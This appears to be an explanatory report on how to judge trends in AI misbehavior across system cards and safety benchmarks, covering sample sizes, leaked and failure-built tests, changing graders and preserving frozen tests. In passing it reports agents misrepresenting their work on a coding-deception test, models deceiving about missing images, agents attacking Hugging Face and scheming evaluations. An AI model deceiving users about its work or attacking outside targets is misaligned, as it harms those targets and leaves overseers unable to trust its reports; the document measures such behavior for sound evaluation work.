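The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 1.5% and 0.5%, n is about 1,550. With 300 prompts, testers would expect 4.5 and 1.5 failures, and would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

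The same threefold gap is far easier to detect at higher rates. Telling 30% from 10% takes about 60 prompts per model, while telling 0.15% from 0.05% takes about 15,700. Testers can easily run 1,550 short prompts, but 1,550 agent tasks that each take an hour may be too expensive.

The real requirement can be higher for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that every prompt supplies independent evidence, but asking 155 prompts ten times each supplies less evidence than asking 1,550 different prompts. Second, grading errors matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of acceptable answers as failures, the measured rates become about 2.5% and 1.5%, and the number of prompts needed roughly doubles. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt can reduce the number needed.

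### Leaked prompts, faulty items and new risks

A test can lose its value before it saturates, or appear to saturate because its contents have leaked into training data. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about such leakage and built an internal version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 31.5% on it. GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same family, scored 81.7% on the original and 5.5% on the internal version. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

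ExploitBench measures ability, so a leak makes a model look more capable than it is. A leaked misbehavior test could instead make a model look safer than it is. If training teaches a model to refuse the exact prompts in an old test, its misbehavior rate on that test will fall even if it still complies with the same requests when they are reworded.

Faulty items are another common problem. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined, counting wrong answers, ambiguous questions and unstable setups as well as leaks. Testers can sometimes repair a fault and keep the test. OpenAI found that it had misconfigured its run of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and published corrected scores for Astra less than three weeks after the originals.

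Developers also change what they count as good behavior. OpenAI used to train models to refuse doubtful requests outright, but it trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which help as far as the company's safety policy allows. For example, a model may explain a topic in general terms and leave out dangerous details. An old test that counts anything short of a refusal as misbehavior would mark that answer as a failure.

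Other tests become outdated because new dangers appear. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) check only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two look for wholly unforeseen behavior. Fixed tests of known risks are the easiest to rerun years later, so the tests best suited to comparison over time may also be the most likely to miss new kinds of misbehavior.

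OpenAI had to add tests for this reason after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The exercise with the forbidden target came after that attack. OpenAI is also developing tests of whether agents contact other agents without being asked. It now sorts the misbehavior it finds in coding work into 11 categories, up from six, so the new totals aren't comparable with the old ones unless someone recounts the older cases.

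Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates, which count a mildly improper answer and a catastrophic one the same. A developer might therefore replace such a test with one that grades severity, even if the old test still distinguishes well between models.

### AIR-BENCH Live, a test designed to keep changing

Designers can plan to update a safety test instead of replacing it every few years. AIR-BENCH 2024 tested whether models would comply with requests in 314 narrow categories of risk, drawn from government rules and company policies. In AIR-BENCH Live, Naphade describes an automated process for updating the 2024 test.

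A program searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules. Language models extract the relevant clauses and match each to an existing category or propose a new category, and people review the results. The first update added 21 categories, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, for a total of 335. Language models then wrote new prompts for every category, old and new. They also produced versions that open with an appeal to authority, and translated the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

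A test that changes this much can't serve as a frozen test, but Naphade preserved some comparability. The same 14 models answered both the 2024 prompts and the new English ones, and the same language model graded all the answers. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. Scores on the new prompts were 0.06 lower on average, or 0.07 without the two models whose filters blocked everything.

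The change in score varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20 and GPT-4o by only 0.02, while Llama 3.3 70B rose by 0.03. Kimi K2 went from the fourth-best score on the old prompts to the ninth-best on the new ones. Naphade says the more compliant models had the largest drops, but Kimi K2 was among the less compliant on the 2024 set, and Mistral Large, the most compliant, fell by only 0.10. Some models may have learned to refuse prompts in the 2024 style, but the comparison can't confirm this because the new prompts differ from the old ones in several ways.

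Anyone who used AIR-BENCH Live to follow misbehavior over several years would need a similar overlap at every update.

### Retiring a test or keeping it as a check

There are good reasons to stop featuring a saturated test. Readers may take a table of scores above 99% as evidence of safety in situations the test never covered. Developers may also keep training against the test after it has stopped being informative. A new test can reveal problems that the old one missed, as Production Benchmarks did for gpt-5-main.

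The old test can be kept to detect deterioration, even when models fail on only 0.5% of its prompts and it can show little further improvement. By the same formula as before, about 200 prompts per model are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 5%. Software engineers call this regression testing, and they rerun old checks after every change to make sure that they haven't broken something that used to work. OpenAI uses the method for jailbreaks, and checked Astra against those it had found in earlier rounds of testing.

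OpenAI's use of HealthBench shows how a developer can keep an old test without giving it too much weight. OpenAI thinks the original version is nearing the point where remaining differences are noise, and recommends the newer HealthBench Professional for measuring progress, but it reported both in the Astra card. Adjusted for answer length, scores on the original rose only from 56.5 for GPT-5.5 to 58.3 for Astra, while scores on the newer version rose from 51.8 to 64.7. OpenAI also reported the unadjusted scores, so readers can still compare them with older results.

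Saturation alone is therefore a weak reason to stop running a test that takes few resources to run. The case for withdrawal is stronger when the grader is faulty, since it can waste time with false alarms or miss failures and make a model look safer than it is. Even then, a developer can save the old answers and regrade them later. Leaked prompts are a reason of intermediate strength, because a low misbehavior rate on them proves little but a sudden rise would still be worth investigating.

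Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. This would help most in cases like Anti-Scheming, where OpenAI decided after an unfavorable result and outsiders have to judge whether the result influenced the decision.

OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing results from its standard disallowed-content evaluation, but it may still run the evaluation internally. If it does, adding one row to each system card would let outsiders compare new models with o3 and GPT-4o on the same prompts. The row would need a note on whether the grader or the policies had changed.

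## Judging whether a published trend has been broken

A reader with a stack of system cards can often find a score for every model of interest and put the scores in order of release. Four questions help to decide whether the result is a trend:

1. Do published scores connect the first model to the last, and through how many tests?
2. How much random error builds up along the way, and do the tests share a scale?
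3. Whose failures did the developer use to build each test?
4. Did the policies, the unit counted, the test or the model change while the names stayed the same?

OpenAI's cards from August 2025 to April 2026 are a good example because they include scores for several generations of models. Most of the cards give the share of safe answers, which is converted to a misbehavior rate below.

### Connecting models through tests

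Two models can be compared directly if both have published scores on the same test. Otherwise, they can be compared only through a chain of other models and tests. For example, if models A and B both have scores on the old test, and B and C both have scores on the new one, A can be compared with C through B. This comparison assumes that B is the same model in both places and that a difference on one test corresponds to a known difference on the other. If no chain connects two models, the scores can't show which one misbehaves more.

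A reader who draws one point per test name will find nearly everything connected. It is safer to start with a separate point for each test in each card and merge two points only when there is evidence that the test stayed the same.

OpenAI's Coding Deception test gives an agent programming tasks that it can't complete and measures how often it misrepresents what it did. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a rate of 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 17.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 25.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. No model appears in both sets of results, which share only the test's name. If the test stayed the same, GPT-5.2 Thinking still deceived far less often than o3, but if the test changed, the rates can only be compared within each set.

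Another deception test uses questions about a missing image. In August the deception rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. By December OpenAI had split the test by how strictly the prompt dictated the answer's format, and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 34.3% on the strict part and 34.1% on the lenient part. Any mixture of the two parts would give about 34%, so the split can't explain the rise from 9%. Either GPT-5.1 deceived more than GPT-5, or the prompts or grader had changed. The December table has no score for GPT-5, so readers can't tell which.

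Outside organizations sometimes publish scores that fill such gaps, but the same benchmark can give different results when different organizations run it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that shows how far published GPT-5 scores on the same benchmark diverge. A wide spread is a reason to keep scores from different sources as separate points.

### Error along the path

The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If a path has k steps with independent errors on a common scale, the standard error of the total change is

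s = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²)

Adding nine steps, each with a standard error of 2 points, gives a total standard error of √(9 × 4) = 6 points. A measured total change of 8 points would then have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so there might have been no change. If testers could run the first and last models on one frozen test with the same precision as a single step, the standard error would be only 2 points. Matching that with nine steps would take about nine times as many prompts at each step.

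When you add up the changes between successive models, the errors of the middle models cancel if each has only one score, used in both of its comparisons, because (B − A) + (C − B) = C − A. This only works if the test stays the same. When a developer runs B again for the next card, B's two scores have separate errors, so they don't cancel.

Systematic errors accumulate faster than random ones. If every new test overstates the newer model's improvement by one point, nine steps add nine points of false progress. Counting changes that are "not statistically significant" as zero can also hide a real decline. A 2-point decline with a standard error of 2 points isn't significant, but nine such declines add up to 18 points with a standard error of 6, which is strong evidence of deterioration.

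OpenAI's disallowed-content tables don't include margins of error or the number of prompts, though the number can sometimes be inferred from the scores. Every score for personal data in the November and December 2025 cards is 0.931, 0.966 or 1.000, which match 27, 28 and 29 safe answers out of 29. A larger set could produce the same scores, but if there were only 29 prompts, each answer would change the score by 3.4 percentage points. GPT-5.1 Thinking's misbehavior rate in this category rose from 0% in November to 6.9% in December, and that rise might come from just two answers.

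The formula also needs scores on a common scale, but a percentage point on one test may represent a much larger change in behavior than a point on another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. On the jailbreak test StrongReject, the October version's failure rate was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than the August version's, depending on the category. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave a single StrongReject score for each of the same two versions. There, the failure rate was 31.7% for the August version and 15.0% for the October version, a difference of 16.7 points.

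A filter probably explains much of this. In December OpenAI said it had removed the StrongReject prompts on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Two models have identical scores in the November and December cards, so the filter was probably already in use in November. Removing such prompts reduces the total number of prompts but not the number each model fails. If two models fail 50 and 30 of 1,000 prompts and testers remove 800 that both pass, the failure rates rise from 5% and 3% to 25% and 15%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10, while the ratio stays the same.

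In OpenAI's case, the ratio of the August version's failure rate to the October version's also changed. The August version failed 1.5 to 1.8 times as often in every category of the October card, but 2.1 times as often in November. The filter alone would not change this ratio, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

### Tests built from a model's failures

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of those failures are the same. A developer then builds a harder test from the 100 prompts that A failed. A scores 0% safe on this test, while B fails only the 40 shared prompts and scores 60%. The new test leaves out the prompts behind B's other 60 failures. If A is the current model and B its successor, the test shows a 60-point improvement, even though the two models are equally safe on the full set. A test built from B's failures would show an equally large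 decline.

Pooling the prompts that either model failed gives 160 prompts, on which A and B each score 37.5% safe. This pool allows a fair comparison between A and B, but not with a later model. If model C also fails 100 of the original prompts, and 60 of these are in the pool, it scores 62.5% safe.

A's score of zero is also partly due to chance. If A repeats only half of its failures on a second run, it scores 50% on the test built from them, and B's lead shrinks from 60 points to 10. A developer should run A again on the finished test before comparing it with other models.

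Experiments on tests of ability have found this bias. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the AFLite algorithm to remove examples that are easy for one chosen model. AFLite trains simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of each example, then drops the examples that the classifiers usually get right. Phang and colleagues repeated this with 18 models on four sets of questions about language and common sense. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

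Models usually fell several places in the ranking when the set had been filtered against their own base model, and none rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. Some of that instability may be noise, because on two of the four sets the strongest filters left all the scores so close together that a few answers could change the order.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that people had written to fool particular models. Most models did no better than chance on its later rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had targeted, scored markedly below chance. The researchers recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to measure the test's difficulty. They studied models that predate today's chatbots, on tasks that measure ability, so the size of the effect may not carry over to misbehavior, but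 the arithmetic of A and B applies to both ability and misbehavior.

The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples that human annotators disagreed on. A safety test built from failures may likewise end up with many borderline cases, where the result depends on how the grader reads the policy.

OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. In October 2025 it added two sets of prompts, one about mental health and one about emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and ran them on both dated versions of GPT-5 Instant. The failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on mental health and from 49.3% to 2.4% on emotional reliance, reductions of 90% and 95%. OpenAI put the update's overall reduction in undesired responses at 65% to 80%. Selecting cases that existing models handled poorly could explain the larger reductions on the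 new sets, though the figures may not measure the same thing. The update probably helped a great deal, but the 65-point drop on mental health is not a reliable measure of the improvement.

The bias mainly affects comparisons with the models whose failures were used to build the test. OpenAI's test of gender bias, for example, uses prompts that drew many biased answers from GPT-4o mini. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o mini on those prompts would be unfair, but comparing it with GPT-5.2 is less of a problem.

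### Changes behind an unchanged name

A trend that follows one label across OpenAI's tables may combine results from different sets of prompts, because the categories have changed. In October 2025 OpenAI reported threatening and non-violent hate separately, but in November it reported a single "hate" category. In December it merged violent and non-violent illicit behavior, and by March 2026 it had separated them again. The March table has no category for personal data.

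A grader's labels can also differ from the policy it is supposed to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported a failure rate of 13.2% on hate for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Changing the unit a test counts can break a trend. Suppose each message a model writes has an independent 1% chance of breaking a policy, and each conversation contains 20 of its messages. A test that grades only the last message, or every message separately, gives a failure rate of 1%, while a test that counts conversations with any bad message gives 18%. OpenAI's newer mental-health test counts different messages from the older one, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be joined. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 31.6% of the time on the older test and 24.7% on the newer one, which OpenAI describes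 as more rigorous.

OpenAI notes in its system cards that scores for earlier models come from "the latest versions of those models" and may vary slightly from those published at launch. "GPT-5.1 Thinking" in a March table may therefore be a different version from the one in the November table. This policy suits a developer checking whether a new model is better than what its customers use now, but a longer comparison that uses GPT-5.1 Thinking to link the two tables may be treating two versions as one model.

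The same model's score can also differ considerably between system cards. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a failure rate on non-violent illicit behavior of 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and zero for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and called the improvement statistically significant. In April, it put GPT-5.2's rate at 0.7%, which reduced the improvement to 0.7 points. On hate, GPT-5.4 was 3.6 points worse than GPT-5.2 in the March card and 1.6 points better in the April card. GPT-5.4's scores were the same in both cards in all nine categories. OpenAI may have corrected the older models' scores or tested other versions of them, but it doesn't explain the difference.

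A dated snapshot helps separate changes in the test from changes in the model. The August version of GPT-5 Instant failed 49.3% of the emotional-reliance prompts in the October card and 31.2% in the card published 16 days later. Both figures are labeled as the same version, so the test or its grader probably changed, and OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change. Outsiders can't run the test to check. The software developer Simon Willison found it "somewhat frustrating" that the GPT-5.1 card relied on an internal benchmark.

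A change in answer length can also signal a broken trend. On the health test HealthBench, GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in April, and its score before adjustment for length fell from 62.6% to 55.7%. OpenAI said it had updated its implementation of the test and recomputed earlier scores. A new grader alone couldn't have shortened the answers, so the settings, prompts or model must also have changed.

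A change in how answers are sampled can change the measured misbehavior rate even when the model stays the same. In its pilot on ordinary traffic, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's original answers with answers regenerated by GPT-5.4. For the next system card, it also had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers from its own conversations, and their misbehavior rates differed from those of the originals. Some of the small differences in the earlier comparison may therefore come from regenerating the answers.

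A system card can change after publication, so anyone who cites one should save a copy and record the date. The original GPT-5.4 card reported that monitors had become substantially better at detecting one group of misbehaviors, agentic misalignment. In the April revision, OpenAI reports a substantial decline for the same group. The page still shows its March publication date at the top, and a note in the revised section mentions the update.

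### From GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5.4

The violence category shows how these problems combine. The table gives each model's failure rate in four successive cards.

| Card | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5.4% | 7.0% | – | – |
| December 2025 | – | 7.0% | 4.7% | – |
| March 2026 | – | 14.5% | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| April 2026 | – | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% |

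There are several ways to calculate the change from gpt-5-thinking to GPT-5.4:

- Subtracting the November score from the March score gives a rise of 11.5 points.
- Adding the three predecessor comparisons, each from the card that introduced the newer model, gives 1.6 − 2.3 + 7.8, a rise of 7.1 points.
- Going through GPT-5.1 alone, with the March scores for the second step, gives 1.6 + 2.4, a rise of 4.0 points.
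- The same route with the April scores gives 1.6 − 3.1, a fall of 1.5 points.

Even the last result depends on whether we add differences or multiply ratios. Multiplying gives 1.30 × 0.845, or a rate about 10% higher than gpt-5-thinking's. The published scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 handles violent content better or worse than GPT-5 did. The rate for GPT-5.1 Thinking nearly tripled between November and April, a larger change than any between neighboring models in the table.

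Other areas give clearer results:

| Area | Published connection | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | GPT-4o and o3 to gpt-5-thinking (August), to GPT-5.1 (November), to GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.4 is probably more resistant than GPT-4o, by an unknown amount |
| Mental health | gpt-5-thinking to GPT-5.1 (November), to GPT-5.4 (March) | A probable improvement since GPT-5; nothing about GPT-4o or o3 |
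| Coding Deception | o3 to gpt-5-thinking (August); GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (December) | Two separate comparisons, neither of which includes GPT-5.4 |

The chain of jailbreak comparisons spans three versions of the test. Gpt-5-thinking failed far less often than GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 performed about as well as gpt-5-thinking, and GPT-5.4 did substantially better than GPT-5.1. None of these steps is a clear decline, so an overall improvement is plausible. That conclusion still assumes that a model that resists the old fixed jailbreaks also tends to resist an attacker who adapts.

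On mental health, the failure rate fell from 53.4% for gpt-5-thinking to 31.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. On the newer test, it fell from 24.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4. Selection may have inflated both drops, but a real improvement is likely because the rate fell on two tests that were built differently.

### What predecessor comparisons support

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that comparing each new model with its predecessor helps to understand "the progression of safety". This design is reasonable for a release decision, because the developer has to choose between releasing the new model and keeping the current one. A comparison with o3 matters little to that choice if hardly anyone still uses o3. Running the new and current models at about the same time, with the same prompts and grader, also avoids most of the problems above, apart from selection.

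A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an absolute limit on misbehavior as well as a comparison with the previous model, because a new model can match its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release. Small increases in misbehavior that each pass the comparison can also add up over successive releases, even if every measurement is perfect.

Whether a trend appears broken can also depend on which older model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 Instant failed 12.2% of the filtered StrongReject prompts, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI reported the decline, attributed part of it to grading errors, and noted that the new model still did better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can often find an older model that the new one beats. Developers should therefore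 name their baselines in advance.

Comparing a model with its predecessor supports a statement such as "GPT-5.4 breaks this policy about as often as GPT-5.2 on our current test". A series of these comparisons can support a claim about direction over several generations if each comparison starts with the model where the last one ended and the results mostly agree, as they do for jailbreaks. A claim about amount, such as "models deceive users half as often as they did two years ago", requires results for the first and last models on the same test, or a tested method of linking the tests. OpenAI's published scores don't support a claim about amount over the full span from GPT-4o or o3 to GPT-5.4 in any of the areas above.

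## Freezing a test: prompts, settings and graders

Between November 2025 and April 2026, GPT-5.1 Thinking's published failure rate on violent content rose from 7% to 20%, and outsiders can't tell whether the prompts, the grader or the model had changed. Someone with complete copies of both versions of the test could have found out by running them on the same model. Keeping a complete copy takes more than saving the prompts, because parts of most tests run on other companies' computers, and those companies can change or close their services at any time.

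### What to store

| Part | What to save | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every message in full, including the system prompt and any planted emails or documents | Someone rewrites a scenario from its description and makes it more or less tempting |
| Harness | The code and the version number of every library it uses | A library update stops the code or changes what it sends |
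| Tools | The tools' versions, and copies of the pages and files they return | An agent meets a different situation from the one its predecessor met |
| Settings | Every value sent, and every value left at its default | A default changes and nobody notices |
| Grader | Its weights, or its exact snapshot name if a company hosts it | The same answer gets a different grade |
| Grading instructions | The full wording, the examples and the cut-off score | Two teams apply one grader in two ways |
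| Transcripts | Every message, tool call and result, with the grade and its date | Nobody can grade the old answers again |

Freezing a test also means freezing its tools, which are easy to forget. An agent that searches the live web will find different pages next year, so a frozen harness has to supply saved copies. Hosted tools can also disappear. OpenAI offered its local shell tool, which let a model run commands on the user's machine, only with a model called `codex-mini-latest`, and withdrew both on 12 February 2026.

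Changes to a test do less harm when everyone can see them. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recommend the versioning practice of the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing framework from the research group EleutherAI. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change would break comparison with earlier results, and record the date and reason. Readers can then tell when two scores come from different versions and should not be directly compared.

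### Transcripts of a model that will disappear

Transcripts take up little space. A test with 300 scenarios, ten runs of each and 50,000 characters per run produces 150 million characters, or about 150 megabytes of plain English text. After a developer retires a model, testers can no longer replace lost transcripts by running the test again, and the transcripts may be the only record outsiders have of how the model behaved.

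Developers can use new graders to score old answers repeatedly. If a developer splits one category of misbehavior into three, it can recount the older models' cases under the new categories. If it decides to start accepting partial answers, it can apply the new rule to every answer it has kept. But nobody can ask a retired model a new question, and its transcripts don't show what it would have done if the user had objected or if the harness had offered another tool.

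A notice period of sixty days is therefore less limiting than it seems, because testers can work out how to grade answers after the model is gone. Before then, they should collect answers to as many different prompts as they can, including prompts for tests they have only half designed, rather than refine the grader.

Testers should store failed requests too, and mark the answers that a filter blocked. Otherwise a later grader will count a blocked request as a refusal by the model. Testers should also keep the grader's raw output, such as a score of 0.62, not only the verdict of "misbehavior", because someone may later want to change the cut-off.

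Publishing the transcripts helps other researchers, but the prompts could then end up in the training data of future models. A team that wants to reuse its test may prefer to share the transcripts on request.

### Settings that testers can no longer choose

Lowering the temperature makes a model favor its most likely next word more strongly. If a model picks option i with probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T it picks that option with probability

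pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a single word decides whether the model misbehaves, and the model picks the bad word 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probability falls to 15.5%, and close to temperature 0 it is practically zero. If the model instead picks the bad word 60% of the time at temperature 1, the probability rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and to nearly 100% close to 0. The effect is less neat in real answers, which involve many words, but a misbehavior rate measured at temperature 0 is roughly the share of prompts on which misbehavior is the most likely response. A rate measured at temperature 1 also includes misbehavior that is less likely.

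Two related settings remove unlikely words altogether. *Top-k* keeps only the k most likely next words, and *top-p* keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to p. In the same simplified case, a model that picks the bad word 2% of the time would never pick it with top-p set to 0.95.

Many older tests set the temperature to 0 to make results easier to repeat, but Claude 4.7 and later models don't allow this. Anthropic restricts top-k and top-p on those models in the same way, and restricts all three settings on Claude Mythos Preview. It suggests steering the model through the prompt instead, but that doesn't help a tester who has to keep the prompts the same. Version 1.0 and later of Anthropic's Python library no longer accept these settings for any model, so an old harness can crash even when it calls an older Claude model that accepts a temperature of 0. A tester who saved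 an earlier version of the library can avoid this.

At least these requests fail visibly. If the service accepted the setting but ignored it, a tester could unknowingly publish a comparison of one model at temperature 0 with another at the default.

For new tests, the simplest remedy is to run every model at its default sampling settings and repeat each prompt several times. For an old test, evaluators can run a model at both temperature 0 and the default, if it still accepts both. The difference in results shows how much the setting matters for that model, though it may matter more or less for another.

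Services that host whole tests create a larger version of the same problem. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that its Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests, would become read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November. It also scheduled its stored, reusable prompts to end on 30 November. A team that had kept its prompts, test definitions and graders with OpenAI could lose all three at once unless it exported them. OpenAI published instructions for moving to Promptfoo, another tool, but a team that follows them should check that the new setup gives the same results on old transcripts.

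### A false decline in reading scores

Asking the same questions under different conditions can produce a false trend, as American education officials discovered in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has measured the reading of American students aged 9, 13 and 17 since 1971. Its 1986 results appeared to show large declines since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the unexplained drop had delayed publication by at least four months and was apparently the first of its kind in the program's 18 years.

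*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 13-year-olds had improved slightly. It would be odd for reading to fall sharply at ages 9 and 17 but not in between. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. The test's design and administration had also changed, but they couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from their data.

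NAEP therefore tested more students in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analyzed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large declines probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context.

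If that is right, the new conditions exaggerated the decline at ages 9 and 17 and hid a small one at age 13, so adding a fixed number of points to every 1986 score would not have corrected the results. The analysts wrote that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP withheld the 1986 figures again. The official table of average scores, *Average student proficiency in reading, by age and selected characteristics of students*, skips from 1984 to 1988.

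A misbehavior test can go wrong in the same way. A tester might give a new model the same 300 prompts as its predecessor but add ten tools to the harness, or place each prompt later in a longer conversation. The difference in the two models' misbehavior rates could then come from these changes, which could raise the rate of one kind of misbehavior and lower the rate of another.

While a model is still available, testers can run it in both the old and new harnesses in the same week. The gap between the two rates estimates the effect of the harness on that model. NAEP couldn't make the same comparison because it couldn't bring back the 17-year-olds of 1986. The 1990 analysis recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. The equivalent for models would be to run a changed harness alongside the old one for two model generations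 before relying on the new one alone.

### When the grading software changes

Since 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of a piece of text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers widely used the service to grade language models. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without offering the older versions, and told users that it couldn't announce every update.

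Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old text with the same service. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Testers split each sentence in two, give a model the first half and grade its continuation. When the set came out in 2020, 21,744 of the first halves scored above 0.5 and counted as toxic. In February 2023, 11,676 did. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% reduction, but these counts give 46%.

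About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the prompts that lost the toxic label, and the largest increases in score seemed to be for sentences containing slurs. The new version may well have been a better grader, but its results weren't comparable with older ones, because a model tested in 2023 was graded more leniently than one tested in 2020.

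HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford, had used Perspective to grade 37 language models on these prompts, adding models at different dates. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37. The share of answers that count as toxic, the benchmark's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models. This led to 24 changes in the ranking, because a model that moves up pushes others down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and climbed from 35th place to 23rd. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places.

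Most of the changes were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top. The effect was larger for UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic. Its developers had published their results only a few months earlier and compared them with scores that other methods received in 2021. One of UDDIA's figures, based on the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring. UDDIA also compared less favorably with the other methods than it had in the original paper once a single version of Perspective had graded them all.

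Rescoring only the continuations can make the problem worse. Researchers often used old scores to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, then obtained new scores for the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this mixture made models look less toxic than when one version of the grader scored both parts.

Pozzobon and colleagues' findings depended on transcripts, so they could study only models whose outputs other teams had published or were willing to share. They recommend releasing outputs along with the date of scoring. They also advise the maintainers of benchmarks like HELM to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores have changed, all the earlier models need rescoring too.

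Rescoring with Perspective is possible only while the service is running. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no help to users who have to switch to another tool. Teams that had never used Perspective lost the chance to rescore anything ten months earlier, because Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February 2026.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. To preserve some of its judgments, they released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive omits the texts themselves for copyright and privacy reasons, so users have to use its identifiers to fetch them from the original datasets, where some social media posts may no longer be available. The scores show how Perspective graded those texts on the day of scoring.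 Researchers can't use the archive to grade the answers of a model released in 2027, but they could use it to check how closely a replacement's scores match Perspective's.

Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit missing from its published documentation. This would distort a comparison over time even if Jigsaw had never retrained the service. A grader with this limit reads all of a 400-character answer but only a quarter of a 2,000-character one, so it could miss more of a newer model's misbehavior if that model writes longer answers.

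### Language models that grade other models

A language model used as a grader can follow written instructions and read a long agent transcript, but its developer may retire it too. OpenAI used GPT-4o to rate answers in the gender-bias test for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5 Thinking to monitor the model's written reasoning, but doesn't say which snapshots. Kowal and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge attempts at persuasion in APE. OpenAI can still use its retired models internally if it keeps their weights, but outsiders can grade new answers with GPT-4o only while OpenAI or a reseller offers it.

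OpenAI shut down one purpose-built grader, the harmful-text classifier `text-moderation-007`, on 27 October 2025. It also shut down the alias `text-moderation-latest` and directed users to the successor, omni-moderation. Hartmann and colleagues warn that users also reach omni-moderation through an alias, so it could change as Perspective did.

A tester can avoid both problems by storing a copy of an open-weight grader. Several exist for safety work, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose prompts include the policy they should enforce. The wording of that policy is part of the grader, so if one team stores only the model's name and another writes its own policy, the two teams have different graders.

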